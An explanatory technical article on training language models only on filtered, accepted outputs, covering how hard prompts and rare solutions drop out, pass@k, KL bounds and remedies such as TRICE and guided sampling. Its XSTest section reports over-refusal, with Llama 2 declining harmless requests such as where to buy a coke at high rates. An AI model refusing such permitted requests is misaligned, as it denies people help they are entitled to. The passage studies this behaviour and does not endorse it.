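# Coverage loss when training only on successful or accepted AI outputs

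## How models are trained on their own accepted outputs

A large language model generates text by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce responses of varying quality. Developers sample several responses to each prompt, keep those that an automatic checker or a human reviewer accepts, discard the rest, and train the model further on the accepted ones. Nobody has to write example answers by hand, and the training step is supervised fine-tuning, which is simpler and usually more stable than reinforcement learning.

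The procedure's weakness is its incomplete coverage of prompts and solutions. If every sampled response to a prompt fails, that prompt contributes nothing to training, and this is most likely for difficult prompts. On the remaining prompts, the model trains mostly on solutions it already produces often, and it may stop producing others. Both losses are easiest to study in mathematics and programming, where a checker can identify correct answers. Developers can also use the procedure to teach a model which requests to decline, but it is unclear whether the same losses occur there, because a model can decline any request, whereas it may be unable to solve a difficult maths problem.

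### The loop

The method has four steps:

1. Draw K responses to each training prompt from the current model, with enough randomness (a high enough "temperature") that they differ from each other.
2. Pass each response through a filter. A response that gets through is an accepted output. The probability that a single response to prompt x gets through is that prompt's acceptance rate, written a(x).
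3. Fine-tune the model on the accepted outputs.
4. Stop there, or go back to step 1 with the fine-tuned model as the new source of responses. One trip through steps 1 to 3 is a round.

Fine-tuning here means maximum likelihood: adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the accepted outputs again. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, derives the loss from scratch. For a set D of accepted pairs, each a prompt x and a response y, it comes (up to averaging) to

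$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the next token y_t, after the prompt and the tokens before it. Pre-training uses the same loss on far more text. Rejected outputs have no term in the sum, so training never pushes them down directly; they lose probability only as the accepted outputs gain it. A prompt whose K responses all failed has no term either. Whatever the model learns about that prompt has to carry over from other prompts.

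### What does the filtering

In mathematics, the filter compares the final answer with a known one. It does not check the reasoning, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right answer is accepted. In programming, the filter runs the code against tests. For software agents, which edit a real codebase over many steps, it usually checks whether the final patch passes the project's test suite.

Chat has no answer key, so the filter is either a person or a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to score responses. Patel points out that people find it much easier to pick the best of several answers than to write a good one. A reward model extends their picks to far more data than they could read, but imperfectly. The one that Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used in *RAFT* matched the human choice on about 75% of held-out comparisons. In safety training, the filter is typically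 a guard model, which is a classifier that labels requests or responses as harmful, safe or refusing, or a reviewer who checks each response against a written policy.

When responses are scored rather than checked as right or wrong, the developer has to decide which ones to accept. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, gives an example with five prompts, four responses to each and a reward for every response. If the developer keeps the best response to each prompt, all five prompts enter the training data. Keeping the five best responses overall takes two from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best response scores only 0.6. The selection rule alone can therefore drop a prompt. However, if the developer keeps the best response to each prompt, one response still enters the training data even when all four are bad.

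### The names

The literature has several names for this loop and uses them loosely.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on sampled outputs that pass a check and discards the rest. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied it to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions per question from fine-tuned LLaMA models, dropped those with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, and added these to the human-written training solutions. One round raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. About 53 of its 100 samples per question were correct, but only about 5 of those were distinct. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 89 correct samples per question but fewer than 3 distinct ones, and it gained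 nothing from the procedure. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the number of distinct solutions drives the improvement.

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) is the version for chat. Dong and colleagues scored K responses per prompt with a reward model, kept the top one, fine-tuned the current model on it and repeated until the reward stopped rising. Later work treats RAFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as one algorithm, including *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which runs it on mathematics with a right-or-wrong check. STaR, an earlier related method, differs from RAFT mainly in drawing a single response per prompt and in showing the model the answer when it fails.

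Expert iteration is an older term from reinforcement learning that emphasizes repeating the process over several rounds. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, use it for the whole family of methods, including RAFT. Their own version draws 96 samples per question, removes wrong and duplicate solutions, and trains from the pre-trained base model in every round instead of continuing from the last round's model. On Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters that had already been trained on human solutions, accuracy levelled off after two rounds.

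Best-of-n fine-tuning keeps the highest-scoring of n samples and maximises its likelihood, which is equivalent to one round of RAFT. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports only marginal gains from this method and then uses the worst sample as well. Best-of-n sampling without fine-tuning selects the highest-scoring response to a user's request but doesn't change the model.

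The name "rejection fine-tuning" is also used when the samples come from a model other than the one being trained. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) defines it with a stronger teacher, such as GPT-4, producing the responses, which most people would call distillation. This affects coverage because a(x) is then the teacher's acceptance rate, and a teacher can solve prompts that the student cannot. All of these methods fine-tune on accepted outputs and discard the rest, so "accepted-only training" is a convenient label for them.

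### Two kinds of coverage

Prompt coverage, a property of the dataset, is the share of training prompts with at least one accepted output. A developer can compute it before training starts. Solution coverage, a property of the model, is the share of test prompts that the model solves at least once in k tries. Measuring it requires a fresh set of problems and many samples on each.

In the invented example below, each row pairs a training prompt with a similar test prompt, and the model answers each prompt four times.

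| Row | Training prompt: accepted out of 4 | Test prompt before fine-tuning: correct out of 4 | Test prompt after fine-tuning: correct out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Prompt coverage is three out of five, or 60%. The last two training prompts are hard prompts, meaning this model has a low acceptance rate on them. Hardness in this sense depends on the model. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains weather-reporting agents, 31.7% of a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts earned full credit and used the required tool, compared with 55.0% for a 27-billion-parameter model on the same kind of questions.

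Two more measures summarize the test columns of the table. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single sample is correct, and it rises from 8 out of 20 (40%) to 12 out of 20 (60%). Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over prompts, and for k = 4 it falls from 100% to 60%. The fine-tuned model solves three kinds of problem more reliably but no longer solves the other two, a loss that pass@1 alone doesn't show.

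To measure pass@k properly one draws more samples than k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, give the standard estimator. Draw n samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. With n = 4, c = 1 and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs miss the correct sample, so the estimate is 0.5. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.44, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. Across the table, pass@2 is 67% before fine-tuning and 60% after, so the fine-tuned model loses its pass@1 lead by the second try. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100. The estimator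 needs independent samples and an n that is large relative to k, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, so four samples on five prompts are too few for anything but a worked example.

Rare successes affect pass@k more as k grows. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems in Chen and colleagues' test set with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with a hundred. For three of the problems, they report the 12-billion-parameter model's chance of success on a single try as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Across those three, pass@1 is 36% and pass@100 is about 80%, because even the hardest problem has a 39% chance of being solved at least once in a hundred tries. If fine-tuning changed the three chances to 0.99, 0.6 and zero, pass@1 would rise to 53% but pass@100 would fall to 67%.

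Training on accepted outputs does not always reduce coverage. Havrilla and colleagues confirm that long training on a fixed set of human solutions raises single-try accuracy but lowers pass@96, the share of problems solved at least once in 96 tries. Their expert iteration, which generates fresh solutions, improved both. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of its single most likely answer rose from 41% to 48%, and pass@96 rose from 72% to 80%.

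### Refusals and XSTest

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. In the standard example, from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), Meta's Llama 2 chat model was asked where to buy a can of coke and declined to help with obtaining illegal substances.

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts of ten types that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones (for example, asking about killing weeds or stealing a car in a video game). It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. Röttger and colleagues labelled the responses by hand. They counted a refusal as full if it left the original question unanswered, even if it offered an alternative, and as partial if it mixed declining with answering. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts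 and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partially refused 2%. Those models are long out of date, but the test still separates refusals of safe prompts from refusals of unsafe ones, which a single refusal rate combines.

### Where developers use it now

Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, and traces it through Llama 2 Chat and Anthropic's early assistant to OpenAI's WebGPT. The technical reports of 2026 provide some of the missing details.

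Rejection sampling is most often used in the supervised stage before reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (2026) describes using it for logic problems, and again for coding and agent tasks, before three stages of reinforcement learning. For mathematics and science, its developers also counter rejection sampling's bias toward easier problems by keeping only those that challenge their previous model. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) places rejection sampling between two reinforcement-learning stages. The model from the first stage writes four candidate solutions per query, a verifier filters them, and the developers train a fresh copy from the pre-training checkpoint on the solutions that pass. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) deliberately excludes prompts on which no sample succeeds, on the grounds that they are too far beyond the model's ability at that point.

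The other big use is training agents, for which *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls the method standard. The case for some kind of filter is strong. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned the model GLM-4.6 on agent runs, and the model averaged 0.421 across the paper's benchmarks with the filter and 0.205 without it, and the unfiltered version performed worse than the original model.

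Much of this agent data comes from distillation. For *Marathoner* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three software environments, and the developers kept the 40,820 successful runs to train a 9-billion-parameter student. If Kimi K3 made one run per task in each environment, about a quarter of the runs succeeded. That rate leaves prompt coverage uncertain, because the successful runs cover about 27% of the tasks if Kimi K3 succeeded on the same ones in all three environments, and 77% if it succeeded on entirely different ones in each.

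The filter often selects for more than success. Zephyrus-R1 keeps at most two successful runs per question and prioritizes those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter text, so it can discard a correct but roundabout solution. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) uses rules to remove repetition and malformed tool calls from expert runs.

Some developers no longer discard every failed output entirely. GLM-5 leaves erroneous segments in the training text but excludes them from the loss, so the mistake stays in the model's context while the model trains only on the recovery. *Iris* (2026) does something similar with up to 10% of the turns in a search agent's run. *Motif 3* (2026) turns the bad decisions in failed runs into new, corrected examples. In the final stage of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the student model writes its own responses and more than ten specialist teachers supply target probabilities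 for every token, with no step that accepts or rejects responses.

Safety data is harder to find in these reports. GLM-5 lists general chat, reasoning, and coding and agent work as the categories of its supervised data, with no separate entry for safety. Patel describes the basic method as adding questions that invite harmful answers to the training set and pairing them with refusals. Dong and colleagues' RAFT experiments used Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" comparisons, so their reward model selected partly for harmlessness. Judging coverage would require knowing how many samples a developer draws per harmful prompt and what share of those prompts ends up with an accepted response, but these figures are much scarcer than the equivalents for mathematics and code.

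## What exact filtering would keep and remove

Suppose a developer could draw unlimited samples for every prompt, filter them without error, and fit the model perfectly to the samples that passed. Every prompt the model can solve would then supply training data, and the model would keep every correct solution it could already produce. By comparing practice with this ideal case, we can trace the observed losses to particular departures from it. The mix of approaches shifts even in the ideal case, and it shifts much further for agents whose results depend partly on luck.

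### The accepted distribution

Write p(y|x) for the probability that the original model answers prompt x with response y. Let accept(x,y) be 1 if the filter lets the response through and 0 if it doesn't. With unlimited samples and an acceptance rate of a(x), the accepted outputs follow the distribution

$$p^+(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,\text{accept}(x,y)}{a(x)}$$

Fine-tuning on accepted outputs targets exactly this distribution. Russo (2026) points out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this distribution is the one that minimizes the next-token loss on successful outputs.

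Suppose a model answers a prompt with three correct solutions, which it produces 30%, 10% and 1% of the time, and gives wrong answers the other 59% of the time. Exact filtering removes the wrong answers and divides the probability of each correct solution by the acceptance rate, 0.41, which raises them to about 73%, 24% and 2.4%. The first is still three times as likely as the second and thirty times as likely as the third, because all three increased by the same factor. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, adopt this distribution as the ideal target for training on mathematical proofs because it removes the wrong answers and preserves the relative probabilities of the right ones. Filtering also raises the chance that the rarest solution appears at least once in a hundred samples from 63% to about 92%.

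A second round would change nothing. The fine-tuned model produces only accepted outputs, so its acceptance rate is 1, and dividing by 1 gives the same distribution back. This holds only if the filter consistently accepts or rejects the same response, which an answer key does but a human reviewer or an unreliable test may not. In Havrilla and colleagues' experiments, accuracy levelled off only after two rounds, which is one sign that real training falls short of exact filtering.

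Prompt coverage is also complete, provided a(x) is above zero. Unlimited sampling eventually produces an accepted output, even if its probability is one in a billion, and after training the model solves that prompt every time. If a(x) is exactly zero, the formula divides zero by zero and there is nothing to train on. This should almost never happen when a correct response exists, because a language model gives every token some probability. However, many samplers cut off the least likely tokens, which can make a(x) exactly zero.

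### The smallest change that satisfies the filter

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to r, written KL(r‖p), is the average of log[r(y)/p(y)] over responses y drawn from r. It is zero if the two distributions match and grows as r puts more probability on responses that are rare under p.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, a paper on safety data that a model generates for itself with the help of an instruction to refuse, use it to compare p⁺ with every other way of satisfying the filter. For any distribution r that produces only accepted responses,

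$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log a(x) + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

On accepted responses, p equals a(x) times p⁺, so log(r/p) is the sum of −log a(x) and log(r/p⁺), and averaging over r gives the two terms. The first is the same for every r, and the second is never negative and is zero only when r is p⁺. So among distributions over accepted responses, p⁺ is the closest to the original model, with a KL divergence of −log a(x). *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves the same minimum, and *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same divergence for text that has to meet a fixed constraint.

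Even the closest distribution containing only accepted outputs can be far from the original model's distribution. Using natural logarithms, its KL divergence from the original is 0.11 when the acceptance rate is 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. Hard prompts, which have low acceptance rates, therefore require large changes even when filtering and training work as intended.

The second term measures how far the training data departs from the model's own mix of accepted outputs. Removing duplicate solutions, as Yuan and colleagues did, evens out the mix. If two solutions hold 75% and 25% of the accepted distribution and the developer trains on them equally, the second term is about 0.14. The added diversity may well justify this departure, but staying close to the original model and spreading probability evenly over solutions are different aims. Training on a teacher model's accepted outputs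 also adds to this term whenever the teacher's mix differs from the student's.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence predicts how much a model forgets of its earlier abilities, in both toy networks and moderately sized language models. In their handwritten-digit experiment, the divergence in the lemma's direction explained 93% of the variation in forgetting, and the reverse direction explained 96%. The lemma can't be applied usefully to the reverse direction, which is infinite under exact filtering because p⁺ gives zero probability to some responses that the original model produces. Lee and colleagues caution that divergence alone doesn't determine performance after training.

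Exact filtering moves exactly 1 − a(x) of the probability from rejected responses to accepted ones, so the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most that amount. If the filter accepts 95% of responses to a harmless question, filtering can't change the model's accuracy on it by more than five percentage points.

### Approaches can lose ground while solutions do not

Suppose a model uses each of two approaches to a maths problem half the time. The first leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time. Of all samples, 45% are correct and use the first approach, and 15% are correct and use the second. The filter therefore accepts 60% of samples, of which 75% (45/60) use the first approach and 25% (15/60) use the second.

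This is consistent with the earlier result about relative probabilities. Each approach covers many individual responses, some right and some wrong. The probabilities of any two correct responses keep their ratio, but the filter removes more of the second approach's responses, so its total share falls. The shift happens only in the first round. After that, the model no longer writes failed versions of either approach, so the shares stay at 75% and 25%.

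The model has lost nothing on this problem, since it now answers correctly on every try. But if it carried its new preference over to a different problem that only the second approach can solve, four tries would include that approach 68% of the time, down from 94% before training. Exact filtering treats every prompt separately, so the preference would not carry over, but in a real model it does.

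### When success depends partly on luck

An agent can make the right choice and still fail, because a server times out or a customer changes their mind. Suppose 90% and 30% are now the success rates of two actions in an unpredictable environment, where the model controls only which action it takes. One round of filtering again gives shares of 75% and 25%. This time, though, the actions' success rates stay the same, so the next round shifts the shares again.

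| Rounds | Maths problem: share of first approach | Maths problem: success rate | Random environment: share of first action | Random environment: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 96% | 88% |
| 5 | 75% | 100% | 99.6% | 90% |

Russo explains the gap between the two success rates by noting that filtering on success selects for both good actions and lucky outcomes, while the trained model can copy only the actions. In text generation there is no outside luck to lose, because the model also generates every token after the first choice.

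Let π(a) be the probability that the model takes action a, Q(a) the chance of success after taking it, and V the overall success rate, which is the average of Q under π. One round of exact filtering changes π(a) to π(a)Q(a)/V. After k rounds on a one-step task, each action's probability is proportional to π(a)Q(a)^k, so the probability of any action with a below-best success rate shrinks towards zero as k grows. If two actions tie for best, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same.

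The same arithmetic applies to text if the filter is inconsistent. If a reviewer judges afresh in every round, approving one style of answer 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, repeated training on the approved answers pushes the model towards the first style.

In tasks with several steps, success rates change from round to round as the model's later decisions improve. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeated rounds still converge, under mild conditions, to the best behaviour available from the actions that the original model sometimes takes. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) had established a similar limit for an equivalent update. An action that starts at zero probability never appears. Any other action always keeps some probability, but this makes little difference in practice.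 After ten rounds, the first action in the example is about 59,000 times as likely as the second, and no realistic number of samples would include the second.

Convergence can also be very slow. Russo gives the example of two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round raises overall success from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to always choosing the better action. By the formula above, the better action would take about 110 rounds to reach a 90% share. In multi-step tasks where later rewards count for less, Brun and Sun's upper bound on the number of rounds needed can grow very steeply with the required accuracy, although they note that typical cases may converge faster.

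### Why one round cannot make things worse

In a one-step task, the success rate after one round is the average of Q under the new probabilities:

$$V_{\text{new}} = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)\,Q(a)}{V}\,Q(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q^2]}{V}$$

A variance is never negative, so the mean of Q² is at least V², the square of the mean of Q. Dividing the mean of Q² by V gives the new success rate, which is therefore at least V. The gain is the variance of Q divided by V. In the running example, the variance is 0.09 and V is 0.6, so the gain is 0.15, which matches the rise from 60% to 75%. If every action succeeds equally often, the variance is zero and nothing changes.

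For tasks with several steps, the same inequality holds at every state the agent can reach, so using the new probabilities for a single step never lowers the chance of success. A standard theorem in reinforcement learning extends this result to using them at every step.

ml-notes' *The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning* began as an attempt to prove the opposite, on the intuition that copying successful runs must mistake luck for skill, and ended up with this proof. The proof assumes that each run either succeeds or fails, that the time taken doesn't matter, and that data and model capacity are unlimited. Russo's theorem makes the same assumptions and also requires that success be possible from every state, so that V is never zero.

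The success-or-failure condition is the easiest to break. In one of ml-notes' counterexamples, the first action always earns 0.1, while the second earns +1 or −1 with equal chance, averaging zero. Keeping only runs that earn more than 0.1 trains the model to take the second action every time, and average earnings fall from 0.05 to zero. In another, the first action always earns 1, while the second earns 100 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Keeping every run that earns something cuts the average from 5.5 to about 1.8, because the filter favors actions that earn something more often, regardless of the amount.

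Scaling each score to between 0 and 1 and accepting the run with that probability restores the guarantee, but a threshold can sometimes work better. In Russo's simulation with 99 volatile actions and one reliably good one, moderately high thresholds improved the average more than this method did, and only very high thresholds made the average worse.

### Four departures from the ideal

In practice, developers draw a limited number of samples, so hard prompts may yield no accepted outputs, and rare solutions can be missing even when a prompt yields some. A solution that makes up 2% of the accepted distribution is absent from a set of 20 accepted outputs about two-thirds of the time.

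They also pool all prompts into one dataset and train a single model on it. If they keep every accepted output, a prompt with a 90% acceptance rate supplies nine times as many examples as one with a 10% rate. This imbalance matters because the model can't fit each prompt separately, so what it learns from the easy prompts also changes how it answers the hard ones.

The fitted model also never matches the accepted distribution exactly. Lee and colleagues show that if it falls short by a KL divergence of δ, its share of rejected responses is at most 1 − e^(−δ). But δ adds up over the tokens in a response, so an average shortfall of 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens makes δ equal to 1, and the bound then allows up to 63% of responses to fail.

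Finally, filters make mistakes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the reward model is imperfect, choosing the top-scoring response from more and more samples can eventually lower the true quality of the chosen response.

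## How hard prompts drop out of the training data

A prompt enters the training data only if at least one of its K responses gets through the filter. Each response to prompt x fails with probability 1 − a(x), so K independent responses all fail with probability (1 − a(x))^K. This gives

$$\Pr(x\text{ enters the data}) = 1-\bigl(1-a(x)\bigr)^K, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{accepted outputs for }x] = K\,a(x)$$

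| Acceptance rate | Average accepted outputs from 8 samples | Chance of entering the data with 8 samples | Samples for a 95% chance of entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | over 99.9% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 | 99.6% | 5 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 57% | 29 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 7.7% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.8% | 2,995 |

A hard prompt with acceptance rate a(x) needs about 3/a(x) samples for a 95% chance of inclusion, so each tenfold drop in the acceptance rate multiplies the number of samples needed by ten. Expected prompt coverage is the average inclusion probability over all training prompts, which equals pass@K on the training set.

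A prompt can drop out even though the model can solve it. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, sampled 64 solutions to each of 2,000 competition maths problems from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and got no correct solution for 147 of the problems. When they drew fresh samples, pass@8 on those 147 problems was 2.2%. If the problems were all equally hard, that would mean an acceptance rate of about 0.3% per sample.

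The same problem arises with software agents, and each sample takes more compute because an attempt is a long run through a codebase. Slinko and colleagues note that a large portion of runs on hard tasks fail.

Hard prompts that do enter the data contribute few examples. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) drew 192 responses to each of 100 counting problems from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base. Each answer is a single integer, such as the median of a filtered range of numbers. The model solved 95 of the 100 problems at least once, so prompt coverage was 95%. But the 34 hard problems, which it had solved at most once in eight earlier tries, supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted responses, or about 18 each, compared with about 112 for each of the other 66.

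Some developers shape this distribution on purpose. *EmbodiedMind* excludes prompts that no sample solves and limits the share that every sample solves. Chaudhry tested a stricter rule, keeping only the 73 of the 100 problems that had between one and seven correct responses out of eight. The model trained on those scored 2.7 percentage points lower than the one trained on all 100, but the difference is close to the change he saw when he re-evaluated one model on a different machine. He concludes only that the selection didn't help.

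### Why easy prompts dominate the training signal

The acceptance rate is the total probability of all acceptable responses, and its gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises it fastest. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla a(x) = a(x)\,\nabla \log a(x)$$

Pooled accepted-only training follows the gradient on the left, at least at the start. Each of the K samples adds ∇ log π(y|x) to the training gradient if the filter accepts it and nothing otherwise, so the expected contribution of prompt x is

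$$K\sum_{y\text{ accepted}} \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) = K\,\nabla a(x) = K\,a(x)\,\nabla\log a(x)$$

Here ∇ log a(x) is the average gradient from one accepted output, and K·a(x) is the expected number of accepted outputs. A prompt with an 80% acceptance rate therefore gets 80 times the weight of a prompt with a 1% rate.

The model usually learns more from an accepted output for a hard prompt, which offsets part of this effect. Suppose one adjustable number controls the acceptance rate, a, through a logistic curve. The gradient of a is then a(1 − a), which is 0.16 for the easy prompt and about 0.01 for the hard one, so the easy prompt has 16 times as much influence on training. The gradient of the logarithm of a is 1 − a, which is 0.2 for the easy prompt and 0.99 for the hard one. If training followed the logarithm, the hard prompt would have five times as much influence as the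 easy one.

A developer can move towards the logarithm by averaging over each prompt's accepted outputs before pooling, so that a prompt with one accepted output counts as much as a prompt with eight. A prompt's expected contribution is then its inclusion probability times ∇ log a(x). With eight samples, the 80-to-1 imbalance in weight shrinks only to 13-to-1, because the hard prompt has a 7.7% chance of appearing. With unlimited samples, the two weights would be equal. Keeping one randomly chosen accepted output per prompt has the same expected effect but makes the gradient noisier.

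*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training method on this change. It proves that averaging over N samples per prompt follows the gradient of pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@N/N, so drawing more samples changes the training objective as well as reducing noise. Dividing by the number of samples, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, keeps only the pass@1 term. *RL2ML* (2026) derives the same correspondence and expresses it as weights on ∇a(x), which are 1 for the success rate and 1/a(x) for its logarithm.

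*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports test-time efficiency gains of up to 20 times over GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. This result doesn't show how the weights alone would affect accepted-only training, because the practical version of the method also makes failed responses less likely. A prompt still contributes nothing to training if all its samples fail.

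Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that filtering with per-prompt averaging approximately maximizes log a(x), while GRPO approximately maximizes another increasing function of a(x), the arcsine of its square root. For our two prompts, the idealized GRPO weights on ∇ log a(x) have a ratio of about 20 to 1, compared with 80 to 1 for pooled training. They note that all these objectives have the same optimum, a model that answers every question correctly. They see no reason to prefer any of them, including the logarithm, to the plain success rate, although they acknowledge that the choice may affect the course of training.

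The argument about the optimum holds only if the model is flexible enough to solve every prompt and is trained until it does. Fine-tuning for a few passes over a fixed set of samples generally won't achieve this, so the prompts' weights can still determine which ones the model learns. The imbalance should shrink as training continues, because as the model fits the accepted outputs for easy prompts better, those outputs affect its updates less, but more passes can't help with prompts that never entered the data.

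### TRICE and the logarithmic objective

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman et al., 2023) had already identified the weighting as a weakness of STaR. STaR approximately follows the gradient of the success rate, so difficult questions contribute little, and the model may "give up" on those it can't yet solve.

Their alternative, TRICE, maximizes the average of log a(x) over the training questions. Under this objective, raising one question's success rate from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising another's from 40% to 80%. The difficulty is obtaining accepted reasoning for the hard questions often enough, and TRICE handles it with a memory:

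1. Store one piece of reasoning for each question, initially from a prompt that may include the correct answer.
2. At each training step, take a batch of questions and have the current model write new reasoning for each.
3. If the new reasoning reaches the right answer, replace the stored reasoning with it. Otherwise keep what was there.
4. Train on all the correct reasoning now in memory for that batch, whether new or old.

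A question with a 1% success rate yields new correct reasoning only about once in 100 visits, but once correct reasoning is stored in memory, the question contributes to training on every visit. However, the stored reasoning comes from an earlier version of the model, which biases the gradient. Questions with no correct reasoning in memory still drop out.

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They tuned a sequence of vectors placed before the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. In the table below, BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 27 difficult reasoning tasks, "coverage" is the share of training questions for which the method found correct reasoning, and dashes mark figures they did not report.

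| Method | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy | BIG-Bench Hard coverage | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 91.6% | 53.5% | 80.2% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | – | 77.9% | – |
| TRICE, correct reasoning only | 67.8% | 98.7% | 72.8% | 98.9% |
| TRICE, also using incorrect reasoning | 72.8% | 98.8% | 74.7% | 98.8% |

STaR failed to find correct reasoning for nearly a fifth of the GSM8K training questions, while TRICE found it for almost all of them. The weighting doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two methods also generate reasoning differently. STaR always takes the most likely next token and trains for many steps on one fixed set of reasoning. On 19 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, its training loss fell below 0.01, which means it had nearly memorized that set and would generate the same reasoning in the next round. TRICE samples at random and updates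 its reasoning at every step.

On GSM8K, plain rejection sampling beat both versions of TRICE, so better coverage of the training questions did not guarantee better accuracy on new ones.

### Tail narrowing

In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) studied accepted-only training over several rounds on four base models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. In the first round, they trained on the original reference solutions. In each later round, they used k samples per question from the latest model and, as in Havrilla and colleagues' expert iteration, trained the pre-trained base model afresh. They call the questions that the model rarely solves when sampled the "tail".

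On GSM8K, drawing only one or two samples per question made Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B worse than they had been after training on the reference solutions alone. Ding and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage, because a weak model with one or two tries solves mainly the basic problems and the next round then trains on little else. With more samples, accuracy rose through the third round and then stopped improving. The first round uses the reference solutions, so the gains ended after only two rounds of training on the model's own outputs.

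They then compared the self-generated data with the original data. On MATH, a dataset of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, the self-generated data contained a smaller share of difficult problems. Its solutions were generally shorter, most often around 200 tokens, and had lower perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model (here Llama3-8B).

The difficulty shift is the most direct evidence that hard prompts drop out. We would expect shorter and more predictable solutions if mostly easy problems survive, but they would also appear if the model wrote plainer solutions to every problem. All three comparisons are between generated data and the original, so they can't show how much the data narrows from one round to the next.

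To test whether the missing questions mattered, Ding and colleagues added a reference solution for every question with no correct response in k tries. Accuracy improved across the models and sampling numbers, which reduced the losses at k = 1 and k = 2 and somewhat eased the later plateau. This is good evidence that the discarded prompts had training value. However, the reference solutions came from an outside source, so their quality may explain part of the improvement.

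#### Guided sampling

Supplying reference solutions means training on text that the model didn't write. Ding and colleagues' remedy is to have the model write its own solutions with help. After the usual eight samples, they pick out the questions that the model answers correctly less than half the time and resample those up to eight more times with one of four kinds of guidance:

- the correct final answer
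- the full reference solution
- feedback on a failed attempt from the larger Llama3-70B-Instruct
- the opening steps of the reference solution, revealed gradually as attempts fail, which Ding and colleagues call state reset

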